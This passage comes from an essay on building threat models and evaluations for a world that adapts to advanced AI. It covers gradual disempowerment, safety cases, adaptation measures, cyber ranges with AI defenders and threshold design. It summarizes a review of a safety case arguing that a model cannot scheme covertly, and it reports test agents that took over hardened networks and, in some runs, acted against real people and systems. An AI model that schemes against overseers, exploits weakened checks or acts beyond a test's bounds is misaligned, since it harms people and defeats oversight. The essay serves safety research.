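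States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on workers, a strike by half of them puts 35% of its revenue at risk. If automation reduces the workers' contribution to 10%, the same strike puts only 5% at risk. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and automating the security forces removes that check on the government. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments that automate this work to states that live on oil revenue, which can fund themselves without taxing their citizens and are often less responsive to them.

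Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Rich automated companies can pay for lobbying and shape what people read. A law that taxed those companies and shared out the money would solve much of the economic problem, but passing it requires a government that still responds to its citizens.

### Whether people would let it happen

Pensioners are an awkward case for this argument. They do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously, mostly because they vote. A defender can reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and that elections have so far taken place in states that depended on their citizens. No one has yet seen how long voting rights last in a rich state that doesn't need its citizens to work.

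People could also keep their share of income by owning the machines, directly or through a public fund. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil and put much of the revenue into such a fund. But Norway had strong institutions beforehand, and it still needs its citizens to work. Ownership also depends on courts and police to enforce it. Norway's example supports setting up such arrangements early, while people still have the power to insist on them.

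Another possible safeguard is an AI adviser loyal to each user, as Buterin proposed in his reply to AI 2027. A clerk's adviser could warn that automation will weaken clerks as a group, but the hospital's adviser might still tell managers to automate because competing hospitals will. Loyal advisers therefore don't solve the problem, although they might make it easier for large groups to negotiate a collective solution.

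Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of slow adoption is more reassuring here than it was for hacking, because people lose influence in this way only when institutions hand over their work to AI. If adoption took decades, voters would have many elections in which to respond. They may not do so, because they would get lower prices and better services well before they lost influence.

*Gradual Disempowerment* therefore also holds part of the world fixed, because it assumes that people's political response will stay too weak to stop the process even as AI transforms the economy, culture and the state. The best reason to believe this is competition between countries, since a government that protects human jobs may fall behind one that doesn't. The paper's historical comparisons lend the assumption some support, but they cannot show that the response will fail. The argument is more convincing about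 which safeguards would weaken than about how likely people are to lose control for good.

A government can test a single model to find out whether AI can do a clerk's job, which is a precondition for this kind of harm. Such tests cannot show whether employers have replaced their clerks, where the state gets its revenue or whether officials still fear losing an election. Because these conditions vary, two countries could use the same model and end up with very different amounts of popular control.

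### Faster decisions on both sides

Kyle Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) describes structural risk, which arises from the way AI and social institutions shape each other. Structural risk can produce a sudden disaster without an attacker or a faulty machine, whereas hackers caused the Binance theft and gradual disempowerment works through a slow loss of influence. Kilian distinguishes social conditions that influence how people build and use AI, AI's effects on those conditions, and harmful feedback loops between the two.

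An arms race over speed is one such loop. In a hypothetical example, two rival militaries each take 30 minutes to check a warning of attack. One adopts AI that lets it strike within ten minutes of deciding to. A 30-minute check is now too slow for the other, so it adopts AI too, and each keeps responding to the other until both have five minutes to check a warning.

With 30 minutes, officers catch 95% of false alarms, and with five minutes they catch 70%. If each side's old equipment produced two serious false alarms a year, and officers had 30 minutes to check them, each side would miss one about every ten years. If the AI produced only one a year, but officers had five minutes, each side would miss one about every three years. Anyone who tested either side's model would correctly find that it had halved false alarms, even though the chance of a mistaken attack had tripled.

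## How threat models and evaluations can include a changing world

In a typical threat model, AI improves while society's defenses stay the same. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) instead hold fixed which AI capabilities exist and who has them, then ask what else society could change to reduce the harm. They call such changes adaptation, a term borrowed from climate policy, where it means preparing for the warming that emission cuts do not prevent.

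### From a capability to its harm

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages. In one of their examples, a company creates a general-purpose AI model (development), and criminals get access to it (diffusion). One of them uses it to write personalized phishing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer (use). An email works, and the criminal gets into confidential files (initial harm). The criminal sells the files to a foreign government, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people die as a result (impact).

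Governments and AI companies can act on development and diffusion by limiting what models can do and who can use them. Adaptation covers the other three stages.

| Kind of measure | What it reduces | In the phishing example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Harmful uses | Make staff contact details harder to find, and punish offenders |
| Defend | The chance that a use causes the initial harm | Train staff, flag suspicious emails and let very few people open sensitive files |
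| Remedy | The impact of the initial harm | Plant false documents among the real ones |

These three kinds of measure match the three factors in the expected-harm formula: attempts, chance of success and harm per success. If each kind reduced its factor by 30%, expected harm would fall by about 66%, because 0.7³ is about 0.34. Several modest measures at different stages can therefore reduce expected harm as much as one very strong defense.

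Bernardi and colleagues offer the framework as a way to think of measures and make no claims about how well their examples would work. The framework also holds access to the capability fixed, although Bernardi and colleagues hope that better defenses will let developers publish models more openly, which would widen access. If developers responded to the 66% reduction by tripling access, and attempts tripled too, expected harm would return to about where it started, so a forecast has to let both defenses and access vary.

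Adaptation also has to continue as AI improves. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which society assesses a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the result. They define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly treats work on the hacking threats that followed Claude Mythos Preview as preparation for the next generation of models.

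### Stating what would make an estimate void

Ordinary risk management already includes describing the outside world. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says an organization should begin by describing the context in which people will use a system, including broader social, economic and political factors. A threat model also needs to state what would make that description false.

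In safety engineering, a defeater is anything that would undermine a safety argument. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each defeater on a card, along with the events that would trigger it and how often they might occur. The card can include events that have not happened yet, such as an expected change in regulation. Current methods usually provide no way to revisit these. For a hospital, an analyst might write: "We assume that staff can restore patient records within three days. This assumption is void if a drill takes longer than a week, or if the hospital moves prescriptions onto the same system."

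*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that lacked such conditions. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it lacked the necessary stealth or awareness of its situation. The reviewers pointed out that AI developers are actively trying to improve many of the underlying abilities, because those abilities also make products more useful. They wanted Google DeepMind to explain what observed behavior would invalidate the argument.

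The reviewers also described how one model could create gaps that a later model could exploit. Google's staff might rely too heavily on a deployed model and let their own checks weaken. Testing the later model on its own would not reveal this problem, because the gaps would be in the company's checks.

The review took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of full-time work for one person. Monitoring the assumptions afterward would require continuing access to information, and Jackson and colleagues suggest using threat intelligence, incident databases and logs of how attackers use AI models. But AI companies hold the logs, so an outside analyst may be unable to tell when an assumption has failed. Participants in the researchers' workshop thought that people who disclose a risk before anyone has a fix might need legal protection.

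### Several scenarios instead of one

A single forecast of how society's defenses will change could be as misleading as assuming they stay fixed, so analysts can estimate the same risk under several sets of conditions. The figures below are invented estimates of the yearly harm from a hacking capability.

| Conditions outside the AI system | Only vetted customers have the capability | Anyone can download it |
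|---|---|---|
| Today's defenses | $20 million | $100 million |
| Faster repairs and recovery | $8 million | $40 million |
| Greater dependence on vulnerable systems | $60 million | $300 million |

Faster repairs and recovery reduce harm by 60% in both columns, so a government could decide to pay for them without knowing how far the capability will spread. A company deciding whether to publish the model needs to know which row applies, because publication could add $32 million, $80 million or $240 million in harm a year.

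Jackson and colleagues add that setting a safety threshold may call for cautious, upper-end estimates. They also discuss combining models as weather forecasters do, by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. But nobody can score a model's predictions of catastrophes that have not happened, so the weights would mostly be judgment calls. Keeping the scenarios separate lets readers see those judgments.

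The main drawback is the labor required. Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of experts' part-time work for each scenario, so the six cells above could take half a year, though the cells could share some estimates. Somebody also has to find out which row best describes a particular country. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) is an attempt to measure a country's capacities. It starts by defining an outcome, such as resilience to a forecast shock, and then identifies the capacities that should affect it.

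### Test networks with active defenders

A test network also contains an assumption about defenses, which can become outdated within months. After Mythos Preview took over a weakly defended network in April 2026, AISI built harder ones in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title took it over in every completed run, with their safeguards against hacking turned off. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

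Stronger fixed defenses make a test harder only until models learn to beat them. AI defenders can improve along with the attackers, so Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added them to their simulated networks. The defenders substantially reduced the attackers' success, but the details of the runs show that such a test can easily mislead.

On the military network, the attackers took over 16 computers when there was no defender and none when there was one. But the undefended attack took about 48 hours over several sessions, while the runs with defenders lasted less than seven hours. In one undefended session of about four hours, the attackers took over only three computers. The researchers ended the defended runs after the attackers stopped making progress, so the defenders may have made a difference, but over equal periods the gap would be closer to three computers than to 16.

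What stopped the attack also matters. One of the two AI defenders on the military network put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. The attackers still made no progress, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts. Anyone who looked only at the score would give the AI too much credit.

On the company network, the stronger AI defender changed the administrators' passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attackers used it to log in and read the new passwords, which the system had recorded. The defenders had started with 30 minutes to prepare, a full description of the network and administrator access to every machine. An evaluation meant to represent ordinary companies should also include runs with a late, poorly informed or restricted defender.

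Making tests more realistic can create new dangers. AISI gave AI agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people and systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened control of internet access and added live monitoring. By October 1 it could resume most evaluations. The controls were necessary, but they may make the simulated attacker less like a real one.

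### Measuring what defenders gain

Uplift studies usually measure how much AI helps an attacker. Researchers can also measure how much it helps defenders by comparing how often or how quickly they finish a task with and without it. AISI has taken a step toward this by using several frontier models to look for weaknesses in a staging environment with the same detection systems and defenses as its live one. Every model found something worth fixing. This is useful evidence for defenders, though they still have to fix the flaws after finding them.

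Suppose attackers need 30 days to develop an attack after a software flaw becomes public. Defenders need 40 days, 10 to write a patch and 30 to test and install it. Systems are therefore exposed for 10 days. AI then cuts the attackers' time to 10 days.

| What AI does for defenders | Days to repair | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 30 |
| Makes writing the repair 10 times faster | 31 | 21 |
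| Makes every stage twice as fast | 20 | 10 |

In the second row, exposure is twice as long as before AI, even though a study of programmers alone would find a tenfold uplift, much more than the attackers' threefold gain. Defenders do better with a twofold improvement that extends to testing and installation. To measure improvement across all these steps, researchers would need the cooperation of hospitals and other organizations that have to keep working during the experiment, which makes it slower and more expensive than testing a model.

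### Review dates and events

Some assumptions become outdated gradually, without a noticeable event, so an estimate also needs an expiration date. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends reassessing a system at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies a possible new risk.

Setting dates for reviewing a threat model is not enough by itself. If conditions are equally likely to change at any time, people who review the model once a year will discover the change six months late on average. Jackson and colleagues warn that a fixed schedule can leave models out of date when AI is advancing quickly and waste effort when little has changed.

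A sufficiently large change in test results would be a better trigger for a review than the announcement of a new model. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", that no model had finished before. This important change would not have prompted a review under a rule based on announcements, because the model was not new.

OpenAI decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework after an emergency, the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. An earlier review might have reached the same conclusions and left more time to prepare.

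### Safety cases that change after release

A safety case gives the reasoning and evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry began using safety cases formally in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that engineers in such industries develop a safety case from the start of design until they retire the system. The paper criticizes AI researchers for concentrating on the decision to release a finished model. A safety case done badly becomes "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision somebody has already made.

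A dynamic safety case changes when new evidence contradicts one of its assumptions. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how an AI company could maintain one. Before release, the company sets a maximum acceptable risk, *T*. After release, its testers keep trying to defeat the safeguards, using methods they find on black markets and social media. The company uses their results to update its risk estimate and must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimate exceeds *T*. If strengthening the safeguards takes two months and the estimate is rising by 10% of *T* each month, the company has to start by the time the estimate reaches 80% of *T*.

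*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds dated evidence to safety cases, along with alert levels for when performance changes. Other fields already use parts of this approach. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a program that monitors medical-imaging AI at multiple healthcare facilities and has specialists investigate problems. The same paper describes an automotive system whose safety case relies on a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions.

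These methods mostly monitor the AI system and the conditions it encounters. An AI company's safety case might also depend on how quickly hospitals install fixes, which the company cannot learn by monitoring its own model. Someone would have to collect that information from hospitals and report it.

Monitors also tend to give too little detail. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that they typically report only whether a system has violated a limit, not how likely a failure has become. If a safety case assumes that 90% of hospitals install urgent repairs within a month, a yes-or-no monitor would give the same warning at 89% as at 40%, even though the company might need only a small correction at 89% and a complete reassessment at 40%.

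### Rewriting a threshold

OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking shows how these methods could be used together. Its plain-language version refers to "many well-protected systems" but does not specify how well protected they are or what attackers could do without the model.

The table fills in those details. It is only an illustration with invented conditions, and OpenAI has not proposed it.

| Part of the threshold | Illustrative wording |
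|---|---|
| Capability | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in at least 5 of the 20 test systems in either group below, without step-by-step guidance |
| Attackers' existing tools | Ordinary hacking software and the best open-weight model available on December 1, 2026 |
| Defenses | Group A: 20 systems with all current repairs and an active AI defender. Group B: 20 systems that are a year behind on repairs and have no active defender |
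| Diffusion | No open-weight model can pass the test |
| Expiration | June 1, 2027, or earlier if an open-weight model passes, criminals start using such attacks, or a survey finds that most organizations are slower to install repairs than Group B |
| After expiration | The strictest safeguards remain until an independent body approves a new version |

Suppose a new model succeeds against 2 systems in Group A and 14 in Group B. It crosses the threshold because of Group B, even though the best-defended organizations are fairly safe. If attackers' existing tools already succeed against 4 systems in Group B, the new model adds 10. The company would use the total of 14 to judge whether the model is dangerous and the added 10 to estimate how much its safeguards could prevent.

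If Group B's defenses later improve, an equally capable model might succeed against only 3 of the group's systems. The company could then ask to relax its safeguards, but the independent body would first have to confirm that real organizations' defenses had improved as much as those of the test systems.

The six-month limit falls within open-weight models' recent lag of four to seven months on hacking. The illustration includes events as well as a date because this lag could change. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025 and cautions that its newer figures do not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in ability. If an open-weight model passed the test, safeguards on the company's own model would prevent less harm, and helping the organizations in Group B would become more urgent.

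### Objections to modeling adaptation

Some people would object that the defenses in an optimistic scenario may never exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". Bernardi and colleagues expect some adaptation to fail because people don't understand the options, institutions lack capacity, or countries don't coordinate. Countries took decades to respond to smoking even after its dangers were widely known.

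The rule suggested for biological defenses is that release decisions should count only those already deployed and tested, and applying it to other defenses answers this objection too. Testing matters because a deployed defense may not work. On the simulated company network, the smaller AI defender locked itself out after four hours, but a checklist inspection would still have recorded an active defender. By contrast, a cautious analyst should count the risk from new dependence on vulnerable systems before those systems arrive, for example once hospitals have signed contracts to move their prescriptions onto one AI system.

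A more serious worry is that AI companies will use adaptation as an excuse to weaken their safeguards. A company could claim that hospitals are now well protected, and hospitals would be harmed if it were wrong. Independent measurement would make such a claim harder to abuse. Jackson and colleagues report support for separating the organizations that help a company build its risk model from those that audit it. A company could also be required to tighten its safeguards as soon as an assumption fails, but to wait for outside approval before loosening them. These measures would not fully solve the problem, because auditors would still depend on the company for some of their evidence. But a fixed-world threshold does not prevent excuses either, since companies already reserve the right to relax safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones.

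More detail can also make guesses look like measurements. If an estimate multiplies three quantities that could each be wrong by a factor of two, the answer could be wrong by a factor of eight. Adding two more such quantities, for defenders' response and the spread of the capability, means it could be wrong by a factor of 32.

However, an analyst who leaves out the two uncertain quantities still assumes one value for each, and readers may not notice. The analyst can instead vary each quantity across its plausible range and check whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, the simpler model is good enough; otherwise, readers need to see the quantity, even if the estimate is rough.

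The best argument for a fixed, cautious test is that outsiders can audit it. A regulator can easily check whether a model completed a 32-step attack, but not whether a thousand hospitals now repair their software in two weeks. Jackson and colleagues accept that thresholds set in advance will probably require simpler, more repeatable models.

Regulators can use a fixed test as an alarm that companies are not allowed to dismiss by pointing to better defenses elsewhere. Once the alarm goes off, a fuller assessment can determine which organizations are exposed and what would help them. The fixed test must not underestimate the risk, but it might if real organizations connect AI agents to their payment systems and the test network has no such agents. Regulators could check for this each year by comparing the test network with a sample of real ones.
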